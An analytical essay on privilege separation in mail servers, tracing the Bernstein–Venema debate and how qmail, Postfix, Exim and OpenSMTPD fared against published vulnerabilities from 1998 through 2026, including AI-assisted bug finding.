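On 17 December 1998, Bernstein read Postfix's documentation and wrote to another security expert about a possible problem with hard links. A hard link gives an existing file a second name, and on Unix systems of the time, a user could generally make one to a file that belonged to somebody else. Postfix deleted any message in maildrop that had more than one name, to stop users from linking other people's files into the directory and having them delivered as mail. So Bob could link one of Alice's waiting messages into another directory, and Postfix would delete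 it undelivered, with nothing to show who had made the link.

Wietse Venema at first defended the disputed features as "deliberate design decisions". Bernstein (1998) then posted *Why you should avoid world-writable directories* to Bugtraq, a public security mailing list, describing four holes. He called the anonymous destruction of chosen messages the nastiest. Another let any local user learn about other people's mail by watching for files in the directory. Later that day, Venema admitted to "a stupid oversight" over the deleted messages and asked the list whether to keep the world-writable directory or move to a set-group-ID helper. The next day, Metzger (1998) replied that Postfix needed only a helper of about 20 lines.

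Venema first tried hiding the file names by removing permission to list the directory, so that an attacker would have to guess the name of Alice's message. But he had never meant the names to be secret, and he estimated that they had about 15 bits of randomness, or roughly 33,000 possibilities, which a program can try quickly. Bernstein objected that any user could still destroy messages. Venema (1999), in *Anonymous Qmail Denial of Service*, agreed that losing mail was "of course unacceptable", and six days later he pointed out that he had offered the hidden names only as a "short-term, interim solution".

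Bernstein was promoting a competing product, and his account of Venema's behaviour is bitter, but he was right on the technical question, as Venema's admission shows. Venema's concern about privileged helpers was also reasonable, and Bernstein agreed that they needed great care. He suggested that kernels should let a server identify the user who had connected to it, which would remove the need for many helpers, but added that "while we're waiting, we need a few setuid programs".

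The permanent change took three years. At first, Postfix made the helper optional and kept the writable maildrop directory as the default. In January 2002, according to Postfix's *RELEASE_NOTES-1.1*, version 1.1.0 closed the directory to ordinary users and made the helper, postdrop, compulsory. Postdrop runs with the rights of a group that may write to maildrop, so an attacker who hijacked it would gain roughly the write access that every local user had before. The helper also let Postfix remove, in the same release, the privileges previously needed by the daemon that collects the messages.

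Sendmail had made a similar change four months earlier, though it gave the group's rights to the whole sendmail program instead of a small helper. By 2002, none of the three mail servers needed a command with root's rights to accept mail from local users.

### What the divisions cost

Bernstein accepted one extra process for every local delivery. He considered the overhead small, partly because qmail also avoided sendmail's repeated permission checks, and said he would not write more code to save the time until somebody showed him a real mail server that the extra process slowed down. Postfix reduced this overhead by reusing daemons, but this weakened the separation between messages.

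A more serious problem is that qmail's front end, qmail-smtpd, checks the domain of an address but not whether the user exists. If a stranger sends mail to "bbo" instead of "bob", a server that checks for the user can refuse it during the conversation, and the sending machine has to deal with the failure. But checking can require access that qmail-smtpd doesn't have. For example, Bob can create the address bob-buddies by putting a file named .qmail-buddies in his home directory, which he may have closed to other accounts.

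Qmail therefore accepts the message, discovers the problem at delivery and sends a failure notice to the supposed sender. Spammers usually forge that address, so the notice goes to someone who didn't send the message. copsewood (2007) blames qmail's modular structure for this in *security based on whose definition ?*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN. The commenter argues that this behaviour may have been acceptable ten years earlier, but that by 2007 people regarded it much like running a server that relays anybody's spam. Administrators could fix it with patches from other programmers, if they knew to install them.

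Postfix's early default settings had a similar weakness. Postfix's *RELEASE_NOTES-2.0* (2002) announced that it would now reject unknown recipients by default. It checks recipients against lists of valid names, normally the system's password file and the alias tables, according to Safari Books Online's *Local Delivery*. Postfix could fix the problem without giving up the division of work because the front end needs to read users' names but doesn't need the right to deliver mail to them.

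Postfix's design still had other drawbacks. For security reasons, Postfix doesn't record on disk which files and programs have already received a message, so it may deliver the same message twice if a delivery is interrupted. Features that need information from several parts are also harder to build. In 2006 Postfix adopted Milter, sendmail's interface for outside mail filters, which requires access to the network conversation and the message's contents together. Different Postfix processes handle the two, and Venema called the effort of connecting them "heroic".

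## Did the divided mail servers have fewer serious holes?

Between 2019 and 2026, researchers showed that an attacker could get root through Exim, the large program that fanf had called lucky, and through OpenSMTPD, the OpenBSD operating system's mail server, which was divided much as OpenSSH is. Qmail's worst known flaw gave an attacker the rights of almost any user except root. The worst memory error reported in Postfix in 2026 might have given an attacker one limited account. Qmail and Postfix, the two older divided servers, therefore did better than Exim, but division didn't prevent a root exploit in OpenSMTPD.

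The table lists the main flaws. CVE numbers are the public identifiers that researchers and vendors use for security flaws.

| Server and flaw | Component hit | What an attacker gained | Did the division limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| qmail, CVE-2005-1513, reported in 2005 and exploited by researchers in 2020 | qmail-local, which delivers to local users | The rights of any user except root and a few system accounts | It protected root but not ordinary users |
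| qmail-verify, an add-on, CVE-2020-3812 | A program that checks addresses | Knowledge of whether a file exists anywhere on the machine | No, because the add-on kept root |
| OpenSMTPD, CVE-2020-7247 | The address check in the process facing the network | Root, with the default delivery method | Only with other delivery methods |
| OpenSMTPD, CVE-2020-8794 | The code that sends mail to other servers | Root in versions after May 2018, any other user before | Only in older versions and some later setups |
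| Exim, CVE-2019-10149 | The code that interprets Exim's configuration language | Typically root | No |
| Exim, 21 flaws, 2021 | Many parts | The "exim" account from outside, then root | Very little |
| Exim, CVE-2026-45185 | The code that receives encrypted mail | The ability to run code, probably as "exim" | Probably a little, since root would take a second flaw |
| Postfix, July 2026 | The logging daemon | Possibly the postfix account, under contradictory settings | Yes |
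| Postfix, August and September 2026 | Mainly the daemon that receives mail | Crashes, skipped checks and smuggled messages | It contained the crashes but not the other two |

### The qmail flaw that waited fifteen years

In May 2005 the researcher Georgi Guninski published three flaws in qmail. One was in the code that enlarges a block of memory as more input arrives. Qmail stored the block's size as a 32-bit number, whose maximum is about four billion. With several gigabytes of input, the number could pass that maximum and start again from zero. Qmail would then reserve a small block and copy a much larger amount of data into it.

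Bernstein denied the claim on his website, and nobody changed the code. He argued that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to a qmail-smtpd process, so qmail could safely assume that lengths fit into 32 bits. This was a good answer for qmail-smtpd, because the script that starts the program limits its memory, to about 7 megabytes on Debian 10, and the program fails long before the number can overflow.

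Fifteen years later, auditors at the security company Qualys came across the same flaws. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) explains that qmail-local uses the same memory code and that a stranger can reach that code by sending a message to a local user. The memory limit on qmail-smtpd doesn't help, because that program passes a message on to the queue without holding all of it in memory. Qualys looked at many qmail packages and found that all of them limited the memory of qmail-smtpd but none limited that of qmail-local.

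Qualys built a reliable attack on Debian's qmail package in its default configuration. The attack needed 4 gigabytes of disk space and 8 gigabytes of memory, far more than most machines had in 2005 but ordinary by 2020. Because qmail-local runs with the recipient's rights, an attacker could take a user's rights by addressing the message to that user. The exceptions were root, whose mail qmail delivers under a separate account named alias, and a few system accounts that don't own their home directories.

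How much the division helped here depends on what the machine was for. An attacker could not replace the operating system or take over unrelated services without finding another flaw. But they could run commands as Bob, then as Alice, and read or delete everything either of them had. For people who used the machine mainly for mail, that was nearly as bad as an attacker gaining root.

Bernstein told Qualys in a statement that his website had mentioned the 32-bit assumption for many years. He said he ran every qmail service with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommended that others do the same. When Guninski asked whether Bernstein had paid a reward for the discovery, Qualys said no, because Bernstein considered it a flaw in the operating system's startup scripts, not in qmail. Qualys added that any reward would belong to Guninski anyway.

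Bernstein's limit stops the attack, and Qualys recommended it as one remedy. But his 2005 answer discussed only one of the two programs that relied on the assumption, and none of the packagers Qualys checked had applied the limit to the other. Qualys' own patch enforced the limit with a four-line check inside qmail's memory code, so the program was safe from the attack whatever the startup script did. Debian shipped a fix within days, according to *Debian alert DSA-4692-1 (netqmail)* (Bonaccorso, 2020).

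The same audit found two flaws in qmail-verify, a program by another developer that Debian included in its package to supply the recipient check that qmail-smtpd lacks. The program ran as root because it has to look for files in users' home directories, and it kept root's rights while it looked. A local user could put a link in their own home directory and learn from the program's answer whether any file on the machine existed, even in a directory they could not open. The program also wrongly accepted addresses without a domain.

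These flaws were minor, but they arose because qmail's strict division had left it without a feature that administrators needed, and somebody added that feature with a new program that ran as root. Qualys' patch makes qmail-verify switch to the user's account before it looks for the file, so that the kernel checks permissions, as it does for qmail-local.

### Exim's limited account

Exim handles incoming mail from strangers in a process that runs under an account named exim rather than root. But the main program is set-user-ID root, as sendmail was, and the same large body of code receives, queues and delivers the mail.

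The 2019 flaw let an attacker run commands without first getting past the limited account. Exim's settings language includes an instruction that can run a command, and the flaw let Exim interpret text from a message as if the administrator had written it. Graham (2019), in *Exim MTA Vulnerability (The Return of the WIZard)*, reported that a malicious email was enough, that the commands would typically run as root, and that attackers were already using the flaw.

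Exim's developers responded in version 4.94 by making the program mark text from outsiders as "tainted" and refuse to interpret it as settings. Qualys then audited the central parts of Exim and found 21 flaws, ten of which a remote attacker could reach (*21Nails*, 2021). Most of the 21 had been in the code since at least 2004. The marking stops Exim from accidentally interpreting tainted text, but an attacker who can corrupt memory can get around it by writing their own text over text that Exim trusts. Three of Qualys' attacks succeeded against version 4.94.

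Qualys did not try to exploit every flaw, but it succeeded with seven. Two gave a remote attacker without a login access to the exim account, and two others took an attacker from that account to root, so a remote attacker could gain root by combining one flaw from each pair. Of the other three, one gave root to a remote user with a valid login, and two gave root to any local user.

An attacker who controlled the exim account could easily become root, because Exim's root processes wrote logs and queue records in directories that the account owned. The attacker could plant a link there and make root write to a file of their choice. Exim's separation was mostly nominal in this respect, since a limited account protects the machine only if the privileged code doesn't rely on what that account controls.

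### How OpenSMTPD's limits failed

OpenSMTPD was divided much better, as one of its developers describes in *OpenSMTPD advisory dissected* (Chehade, 2020). The process that handles connections from untrusted machines runs under its own account, confined to an empty directory. Another process keeps root, but its only jobs while the server is running are to open users' .forward files, check passwords and create the processes that deliver mail.

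In January 2020 Qualys emailed Chehade to say it had found a vulnerability and would send details later. While he waited, he read the code for the root process, because a bug there could do the most damage. He spent hours on the part that creates delivery processes and found nothing wrong. The draft report arrived the next morning. The bug was in the unprivileged process, but an attacker could still use it to gain root access.

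That process checks the sender's and recipient's addresses for forbidden characters. According to Qualys' *LPE and RCE in OpenSMTPD (CVE-2020-7247)* (2020), an error in the check let through an invalid name if the address had no domain. OpenSMTPD later put the sender's address into a command line and passed that line to the shell, the Unix program that interprets typed commands. Some of the forbidden characters have a special meaning to the shell, so it ran part of the address as a command. Qualys says it borrowed from the Morris worm's attack on sendmail to make its own attack practical.

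The attack corrupted no memory, and every process ran as written. Confining the network process therefore didn't help, because the attacker didn't need to take it over and only needed it to accept a string as valid and pass it on. Chehade doubted that more checks would have helped, because people who misunderstand a rule will repeat the mistake in the second check.

The mistake in the address check dated from 2014 and was harmless at first, because OpenSMTPD at the time delivered mail with built-in code that didn't use the shell. In May 2018 the developers moved delivery into separate programs, partly to keep the root process simple. They started those programs through the shell to avoid writing their own command parser, which might have had bugs. Both reasons were sensible, but the change made safe delivery depend on an address check elsewhere in the program that nobody had revisited.

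Whether the command ran as root depended on the delivery method. Normally, OpenSMTPD gives up root and takes on the recipient's rights before it runs the delivery command, and it does not deliver mail to root. The default method, mbox, was an exception because it keeps all mailboxes in one shared directory where users cannot create files. OpenSMTPD therefore started the delivery program as root, and that program had to give up root itself. The attacker's command ran before it did, and so ran as root.

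Chehade fixed the check but thought this was not enough while delivery still ran with root privileges. He proposed starting mbox's delivery program without the shell, refusing all delivery to root, and having OpenSMTPD create and lock the mailbox itself so the delivery program would no longer need root. Each change would limit the harm from another bad address even if nobody recognized it as bad.

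Less than four weeks later, Qualys announced another way to gain root access. Its *LPE and RCE in OpenSMTPD's default install (CVE-2020-8794)* (2020) describes a bug in the code that sends mail to other servers and reads their untrusted replies. If the last line of a reply was shorter than expected, OpenSMTPD read past its end and treated whatever came next in memory as part of the reply. Errors of this kind usually crash a program or leak a little data.

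Here the reply ended up in the envelope, the file in which OpenSMTPD records a queued message's sender, recipient and delivery instructions. NSFOCUS's *OpenSMTPD Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2020-8794) Threat Alert* reports that commands were injected into the envelope file and then run by the server as root. The delivery code trusted the envelope, which was the server's own file.

An outgoing connection is not necessarily safer than an incoming one, because a stranger can make the server connect to the stranger's machine by sending a message that the server will have to return. Qualys thought that this version of the attack also required the attacker to crash OpenSMTPD and wait for somebody to restart it. An attacker did not have to wait if local users sent mail to a server the attacker controlled.

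### What one part may believe from another

Both OpenSMTPD flaws lay in how text passed from one part of the server to another. A part with few privileges accepted text from an untrusted source, and a part that could act as root treated that text as already checked or as the server's own record. The separate processes, the separate accounts and the confined directory all worked.

Exim's 2021 flaws include the same mistake. Exim keeps a queued message's addresses in a line-based file, and an address that contained a line break could add its own lines. Qualys compared the effect to that of CVE-2020-8794. Another flaw was in a part of Exim that was well divided. An unprivileged process interprets a user's mail filter and reports to a root process through a private channel, but Exim left the sending end open to programs that the filter started. The root process accepted whatever arrived without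 checking it, including the stated length of each piece of text.

Postfix had a mild form of the problem until September 2026. OpenAI's security team found that a local user could add lines to a mailbox file by putting line breaks in the envelope of a submitted message. According to Postfix (2026), the submission helper postdrop now refuses such characters, which is also meant to prevent other kinds of misuse. The consequence was small compared with OpenSMTPD's, because a Postfix queue file cannot name a command or a file for delivery.

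Qmail's format, with its zero bytes, would have prevented the line-break trick. OpenSMTPD and Exim relied on an earlier part of the program to remove the dangerous characters. It's safer if dangerous text has no special meaning to the part that receives it, and safer still if that part doesn't accept requests to run commands.

### What AI tools found in 2026

In 2026 AI tools began to find old bugs in mail servers in large numbers. On 12 May *Dead.Letter (CVE-2026-45185)* (Kirschbaum and Luksenberg, 2026) announced that an early version of a bug-finding product from the security company XBOW had found a critical hole in Exim. The person recounting the discovery had never read Exim's source before. The bug is in the code that handles the end of an encrypted connection. Exim frees a block of memory and later writes a single character into it, which is enough to let an attacker run code without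 logging in. Debian's *CVE-2026-45185* lists 4.99.3 as the fixed version and limits the problem to certain configurations with GnuTLS, one of two encryption libraries that Exim can use.

The attacker gains the rights of the process that receives mail. In Qualys' 2021 attacks, an outsider who took over that process gained the rights of the exim account, and the same is probably true here.

Postfix received far more attention, and its developers published the results in unusual detail. The first batch came in May in *Postfix stable release 3.11.2*, an announcement passed on by a developer of the Gentoo operating system (James, 2026). Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had found most of the bugs. The bugs included missing guards against overflowing numbers in three source files, the same general kind of error as qmail's. Venema thought the numbers were unlikely to overflow because Postfix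 limits the size and number of objects it keeps in memory. These limits are part of Postfix's design, so they don't depend on whoever writes the startup script.

In July Postfix (2026) fixed fifteen more defects. Qualys found all of them with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Three could corrupt memory. Two of these required the attacker to control a directory server or mail filter that Postfix consulted, or to intercept the connection to it. The third, in the logging daemon, might have let a local user gain the rights of the postfix account if an administrator had given contradictory settings for the log file. That would be a serious breach of the mail system, but it would not give the user root access.

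Another July defect is a small example of the limits working. The delivery program, local, didn't guard against a user's mailing lists including each other in an endless chain, so a user could exhaust the program's memory. But this affected at most two delivery processes, both for the user who caused the problem.

In August, Postfix (2026) listed fifteen defects reported by Qualys and OpenAI. James (2026), in *Postfix stable release 3.11.6*, summed them up as "at most DoS" (denial of service), meaning that an attacker can stop the server from working but gain nothing else. That slightly understates one defect, in which the receiving daemon, smtpd, did not discard a message it had rejected. A stranger could then send a second message that skipped some of the administrator's rules on recipients and, in some setups, the outside mail filter.

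The September release dealt with message smuggling, an attack that exploits a difference in how two mail servers detect the end of a message. The attacker hides a second message inside the first, and the receiving server accepts the hidden one as genuine mail from the sending server. Postfix had a defence by January 2024, but a gap remained in an optional setup where one Postfix server passes mail through a filter to another. The second server applied strict line-ending rules to outside machines, but by default it exempted machines on its own network, including the first server.

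Privilege separation does little against a smuggled message or a skipped rule. The attacker wants the server to accept a message it should have refused, which doesn't require becoming root or taking over a process. The part of the server that makes this decision already has the rights it needs to accept the message.

The September release also added a warning for administrators whose address databases are owned by root but sit in a directory that root doesn't own, since this could let another account gain more privileges. Postfix only warns, because refusing to work would break existing systems. So there may be ways to gain privileges on a misconfigured Postfix machine, even though none of these announcements describes a bug that gives an outsider root access.

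More than half of the July and August defects were at least twenty years old. Venema wrote that he had always known there would be mistakes, and that this was "the reason why Postfix has its architecture and safety nets". He added that the error rate, in a program of over 150,000 lines, was still lower than the one he had designed for. At his old rate of one bug per thousand lines, there would be about 150, and the two lists contain thirty. But this comparison understates Postfix's error rate, because it leaves out bugs fixed in earlier releases and those nobody has found yet. His first claim has better support, since dozens of old mistakes came to light within a few months and the worst of the memory errors gave access to, at most, a limited account.

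### Why counting holes proves little

Defect counts are a poor measure of how serious the holes were. Postfix listed thirty defects in two months of 2026, against 21 for Exim in 2021, but Postfix's lists include a case where a program scanned the queue more often than it needed to. Exim's security fixes, meanwhile, left out a serious bug. In 2019 its developers fixed a bug that seemed only to crash a process, and didn't mark the fix as a security fix, so Debian's older version never received it. Two years later Qualys used the same bug to run commands remotely on that version, which had every known security patch.

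Official severity scores don't solve this. Ubuntu's *CVE-2005-1513* (2020) rates the qmail flaw "critical", at 9.8 out of 10, although an attacker could not get root with it. The score reflects complete loss of confidentiality and control over the affected program's own domain, and it does not separately record the accounts that stayed safe.

The programs also differ in many ways besides how they are divided. Qmail is small and lacked features that administrators came to need, so some of the risk moved into patches like qmail-verify. It isn't obvious whether holes in such a patch should count against qmail. Postfix has about nine times as much code as qmail 1.01 and does far more. In 2021 Qualys cited an estimate that Exim ran on 60 per cent of internet mail servers, and that popularity makes a hole in it more valuable to criminals and more interesting to researchers.

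Bernstein and Venema were both security experts who expected attacks from the start, so they might have written an undivided server with fewer holes than most people's divided ones. OpenSMTPD's developers were also careful and divided their program, but it still had two holes that let a remote attacker gain root. With only four programs that differ in so many ways, nobody can work out how much of the result comes from the division.

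Scrutiny is a little easier to compare, because Qualys has examined all four servers. It found a way to gain root access through Exim and OpenSMTPD, and access to nearly every account except root through qmail. The Postfix announcements list only lesser problems that it found. But Qualys studied the servers in different years, and it had help from an AI model with Postfix, while its published accounts of the earlier audits don't mention such help. Qmail's flaw was public for fifteen years before anyone showed that it could be exploited, so a server may have few reported holes just because few people were looking for them.

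A comparison within one program avoids most of these difficulties, since the developers, the code and the bug are the same. OpenSMTPD provides two. With CVE-2020-7247, a server that used mbox delivery ran the attacker's command as root. One that delivered by LMTP, a protocol for handing mail to a separate mailbox program, ran it without root's rights, and one that used the maildir format was unaffected. With CVE-2020-8794, the attacker got root on versions after May 2018 but only other users' rights on older ones. Qualys also tested that flaw against a release with some of the developers' recent changes, and the attacker got root with mbox but only other users' rights with maildir. In these cases, the harm depended on whether the delivery step still had root when the attacker's text reached it.

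## Was qmail protected by separation or by having few bugs?

Bernstein gives separation no credit for qmail's record. In 2007 he reviewed the design and concluded that qmail had survived because it had few bugs and little code. He wrote that its limits on privilege "didn't help at all" and that the principle of least privilege was "fundamentally wrong". This reversed his position of the 1990s, when he listed "Do as little as possible as root" and the use of mutually untrusting programs among the reasons qmail was secure.

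### From bug counts to trusted code

Bernstein defines a bug as a program feature that violates the user's requirements, and a security hole as one that violates the user's security requirements, so every security hole is a bug. He argues that if programmers make one mistake in every *N* words of code, a computer with 10,000*N* words of code has about 10,000 bugs, many of which are presumably security holes.

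Programmers can reduce that number by making fewer mistakes or by doing the same job with less code. They can also reduce the amount of trusted code, meaning code whose bugs could break the user's security requirements, whether or not anyone meant to trust it. Roughly:

possible holes ≈ bug rate × amount of code × share of the code that is trusted

Suppose better habits cut the mistakes to one in every 5*N* words, and the programmers also halve the code. The computer then has 1,000 bugs. If only 1 per cent of the code is trusted, about ten of those bugs could be security holes. Bernstein hoped to reach zero, because programmers have time to check a small amount of trusted code very thoroughly.

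By Bernstein's account, qmail succeeded in having few bugs and little code but failed to reduce the amount of trusted code. Its last release, in 1998, had 124,540 words, about half as many as sendmail, and in 2007 he knew of four bugs in the 1.0 series. At Venema's old rate of one bug per thousand lines, qmail's roughly 16,000 lines would have had about 16. At the industry average of ten to twenty per thousand lines, which Venema gives in his 2009 slides for IBM Research, they would have had 160 to 320. Four is very few, though it includes only the bugs Bernstein knew about. Since 1997 he had offered $500 for the first verifiable security hole in qmail. Nobody had collected it by 2007, when he raised it to $1,000.

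However, qmail had few bugs partly because it was divided into separate programs. Bernstein says that its processes cannot touch each other's variables and that each has little to keep track of, which gives the programmer fewer chances to make a mistake. He also says that qmail needed less code because it left permission checks to the kernel, which it could do only because it applied least privilege to deliveries.

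### Why a confined program can still do harm

Bernstein's main example against least privilege comes from Netscape, an early web browser. A browser has to look up a site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS) before it can connect, and Netscape left this to a separate program, the DNS helper. In 1996 Ian Goldberg and three colleagues described a way to stop the helper from using the local disk, which it didn't need.

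In 2002 CERT/CC announced a buffer overflow in the library code for such lookups. An attacker who used it to take over the confined helper could not open the user's files but could falsify every later lookup. When the user typed the name of a bank, the browser would connect to the attacker's machine instead. The bug was therefore still a security hole despite the confinement. McCamant, in *Defensive programming and design, part 2*, a set of course slides from the University of Minnesota, uses the helper as an example of "ineffective privilege separation", because the attacker still gets private data, from the web instead of the disk.

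Bernstein judged qmail the same way. An intruder who controlled qmail-remote couldn't take over the machine, but could steal or alter all mail sent to other servers, even if strong encryption protected the network connections. For the server's users, this would be "a security disaster" even if the intruder never gained root access.

An attacker often doesn't need root on an ordinary computer either. In 2004 Bernstein asked students in a Unix security course to find new holes, and he published 44. Most were in programs people don't usually consider part of a system's security. One was in a library for playing films. A malicious film could take over the player, which ran with the user's rights, and then read and change all of the user's files.

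Bernstein is blunter in the slides for his 2007 talk than in the paper. He calls his effort to minimize privilege "stupid", because it distracted him from reducing the amount of trusted code.

### The total-compromise test

Bernstein illustrates his alternative with the sendmail code that extracted an address from a message's header, where the 2003 flaw typically gave strangers root. He imagines running the same faulty code under two restrictions. It can read one message and nothing else, and its only effect on the rest of the system is to print one string. A malicious message could still take over the code completely, and the attacker could then choose the string. But whoever writes a message already chooses the address in it, so the attacker would gain nothing.

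This means we can test any part of a system by asking what an attacker who fully controlled it could do that they could not do before. An attacker who controlled the restricted address extractor could do nothing new. One who controlled the DNS helper could redirect the user's connections, and one who controlled qmail-remote could read and change other people's mail. If controlling a part gives an attacker no new abilities, that part is untrusted in Bernstein's sense, and its bugs do not matter for security.

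The test can also be written in symbols. Let *A*(*s*) be everything that a source of data *s*, such as the sender of a message, is allowed to bring about. Let *R*(*P*) be everything that any code at all could bring about if it replaced the part *P* and ran under the same restrictions. Then *P* passes if

*R*(*P*) ⊆ *A*(*s*)

that is, if everything in *R*(*P*) is also in *A*(*s*). A designer who follows least privilege makes *R*(*P*) as small as the job allows but may never compare it with *A*(*s*). The DNS helper had no access to files it didn't need, and it failed because the job itself gave it power over every lookup.

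Bernstein's fullest example is jpegtopnm, a program that converts a compressed JPEG picture into a bitmap, a plain grid of coloured dots. He explains how to confine it with standard Unix tools. An administrator's program moves the converter to an empty directory, forbids it to open files or network connections or to start other processes, and limits its memory. It also gives each running copy its own account, because processes that share an account can interfere with each other. The converter can then only read the picture and write the bitmap.

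A malicious JPEG may still take over the converter and make it write any bitmap the attacker likes, but the attacker could have got the same bitmap by sending an ordinary JPEG of it. Bernstein's student Ariel Berkman rebuilt the picture viewer xloadimage almost entirely out of converters like this one. Bernstein admits that the argument depends on the processor not leaking secrets from one process to another, an assumption he calls debatable.

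He calls such a step a single-source transformation. It turns data from one source into output that this source was allowed to control anyway.

A hijacked address extractor can print a string that a working one never would, such as an address containing a line break or a shell command. A hijacked picture converter can write a malformed bitmap that attacks the program displaying it. The program that receives the output therefore has to handle every possible output safely, including those that correct code would never produce. A 2020 flaw in OpenSMTPD gave attackers root because the delivery code relied on an earlier part of the server to remove dangerous characters.

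A reader named Rennie raised a similar objection in a comment on Schneier's (2007) blog post *Thoughts on the Security of qmail*, which quoted Bernstein's attack on least privilege. Rennie argued that if untrusted code can pass any data back to trusted code, it can violate security, so the whole system is either trusted or untrusted. That goes too far, because separation can reduce the amount of trusted code to check. If an untrusted converter turns a JPEG into a plain bitmap, the trusted program that displays the bitmap can be much simpler than one that decompresses JPEGs. But the programmers of the display program still can't assume that the converter has worked correctly.

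### Merging data from several sources late

Most programs handle data from more than one source, which makes the test much harder to pass. For example, a mail reader might show a list of 200 subject lines. Each sender may choose one line and must not affect the other 199. Code that processes the whole list can change every line, and any of the senders might be the attacker. In the notation above, *R*(*P*) must fit inside *A*(*s*) for every sender *s*.

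Bernstein advises merging the data as late as possible. Suppose the mail reader first puts all the subjects into one file, then decodes foreign characters and shortens long lines. A bug in the decoding or shortening could let one message alter another's entry, so all of that code is trusted. If the program decodes and shortens each subject separately before building the list, decoding and shortening become single-source transformations, which it can confine like the picture converter. Only the code that builds and displays the finished list is still trusted.

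He applies the same idea to cross-site scripting, an attack in which a stranger's text, such as a comment on a web page, contains a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. A website typically combines text from many people into one page, and all the code that combines or later transforms the text has to guard against such scripts. If the pieces stayed separate until the browser displayed them, only the code that finally merged them would have to do this.

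Some code always has to be trusted. Bernstein's slides mention the code that labels each piece of data with its source and carries the label along, and the code that protects network connections. He saw no reason for trusted code to be a large part of a computer's software.

Qmail and Postfix mostly fail the test. All copies of qmail-smtpd run under the same account, so a hijacked copy might interfere with another that is receiving someone else's mail. Postfix reuses its daemons, so an attacker who hijacks smtpd can also tamper with mail from clients that connect later. Bernstein admitted that he had put none of qmail's code into the kind of prison he was now recommending.

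Many programmers would object that starting a confined process for every address or picture takes too long. Bernstein replied that people needed secure systems immediately, "even if they are ten times slower". He predicted that the extra work would eventually take little time, because a small fraction of the code uses most of a computer's processing power.

### The case for limiting damage

Venema also starts from the rate at which programmers make mistakes, but he expects new bugs to keep appearing. In his 2009 slides, he estimated that programmers create 50,000 a year. One of his strategies is therefore to "Plan for failure" by limiting what each error can do. He objected in his 2010 slides for IBM Research that a single privileged program has "no damage control", so one mistake can be fatal.

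The total harm from security holes depends on how many there are and how much harm each one does. The harm per hole wouldn't matter if Bernstein could get the number to zero, but it matters a great deal if Venema is right that some bugs will always remain. They agree that fixing holes one at a time as people find them doesn't make software secure.

They also disagree about how much a low bug count proves. Bernstein thought that careful review finds most bugs and that the subtle ones add little to the total. Venema observed that "Buggy software works" because ordinary users keep to well-tested parts of a program, whereas attackers look for the untested parts. The integer overflow in qmail fits Venema's description well. Ordinary users don't send header lines several gigabytes long, so normal use would never have revealed it.

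Several of Schneier's readers agreed with Venema without mentioning him. Brandioch Conner wrote that "You cannot know that your code is perfect", so you have to limit what an attacker can reach. John Simpson, who knew qmail well, thought that programmers should write better code and also limit the damage from future bugs. Bernstein objects to doing both because limiting damage takes attention from more useful work. That may have been true for him, but his only evidence is his experience with one program.

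Other readers pointed out that confining the picture converter is itself least privilege. This is a good objection to calling the principle "fundamentally wrong", because confining untrusted code and applying least privilege use the same tools: separate accounts, empty directories and limits on what a process may open. Another reader, partdavid, replied that untrusted code cannot violate the security rules at all, whereas code under least privilege can violate them "a bit". A part satisfies least privilege once it has only the rights it needs, but the designer may then have to change its job to pass the total-compromise test, for example by giving each message its own process.

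Bernstein's earlier writing also supports limiting privilege. In January 1999 he reviewed eight sendmail holes from 1993 to 1997 that let attackers run programs under accounts they had no right to use. He concluded that four would have been impossible if sendmail had not been set-user-ID, and two more if it had delivered local mail under the recipient's account. Ordinary limits on privilege would therefore have stopped six of the eight completely. Guarding against the last two, both remote attacks, would have required running the code that converts headers "in a controlled playground", which is much like the prison he described in 2007.

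The four set-user-ID holes show why limiting privilege sometimes removes a hole instead of just reducing the damage. If a program runs with only the rights of the local user who started it, that user gains no new rights by taking it over, so the program passes the test for that user.

Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, accuses Bernstein of intellectual dishonesty for comparing qmail only with sendmail and ignoring the mail servers Postfix, Exim and Courier. He also thinks the cash prize proves little, because a lack of reports may mean a lack of interest, and because Bernstein wrote the rules himself and excluded denial-of-service attacks, by far the most common kind. Yet he praises the idea that a bug in header-parsing code need not be a security hole, though he thinks this is very hard to guarantee in C.

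The omission of Postfix matters more than the tone, because Postfix is the best evidence against Bernstein's explanation. Dozens of old defects in Postfix came to light in 2026, yet the worst of the memory errors among them endangered only one limited account. Having few bugs therefore cannot be the only way to get a good record. Separation isn't the only reason for Postfix's record, though, since Postfix also limits the memory its programs use and has other defences.

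Comparing qmail only with sendmail also exaggerates how special qmail was. McCamant notes that all mail servers, "even Sendmail", have become more secure since the 1990s.

### Both views after the 2020 attack

When Bernstein wrote that limits on privilege hadn't helped qmail, nobody had published a working attack on it, so the limits had not yet had an attack to contain. The 2020 attack, the first real test of both views, let a stranger run commands as almost any user, but not as root.

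By Bernstein's standard this was a complete failure. His prize offer had given "a way for a user to exploit qmail to take over another account" as an example of a security hole, and the attack provided one. He blamed the missing memory limit on the system's startup scripts, but an attacker could read a user's mail whoever was at fault. The outcome supports his claim that almost all of qmail's code was trusted, including code that never had root. It also shows that one old mistake can defeat a defence based on having few bugs. In his 2007 slides, Bernstein had called that mistake qmail's closest approach to a security hole and said that only "pure luck" had kept it harmless.

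But the claim that limits on privilege "didn't help at all" was no longer true. If qmail-local had run as root, the same attack would have given the stranger control of the whole machine.

Venema (1997) had warned about unlimited input long before. In *Denial of service (qmail-smtpd)*, posted in June 1997, he reported that a stranger could use up a qmail machine's memory by sending endless commands, and he asked for a limit on the length of each command. Bernstein answered in *Wietse Venema's slander* that Unix already lets administrators limit each process's memory, and that writing separate limits into every program was "remarkably bad engineering". He later added that somebody had found in 2001 that Postfix was missing a limit, so an attacker could use up memory on a machine without system limits.

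Both methods therefore failed when somebody forgot a limit, but the consequences differed. The missing limit in Postfix let an attacker exhaust the memory, while the one in qmail let an attacker run commands, because qmail's code was safe only if the limit existed. The fix Venema asked for in 1997 would not have stopped the later attack, which used a long line inside the message instead of a long command. His general practice probably would have, since Postfix, according to its early documentation, breaks long lines into pieces of reasonable size and rejoins them on delivery.

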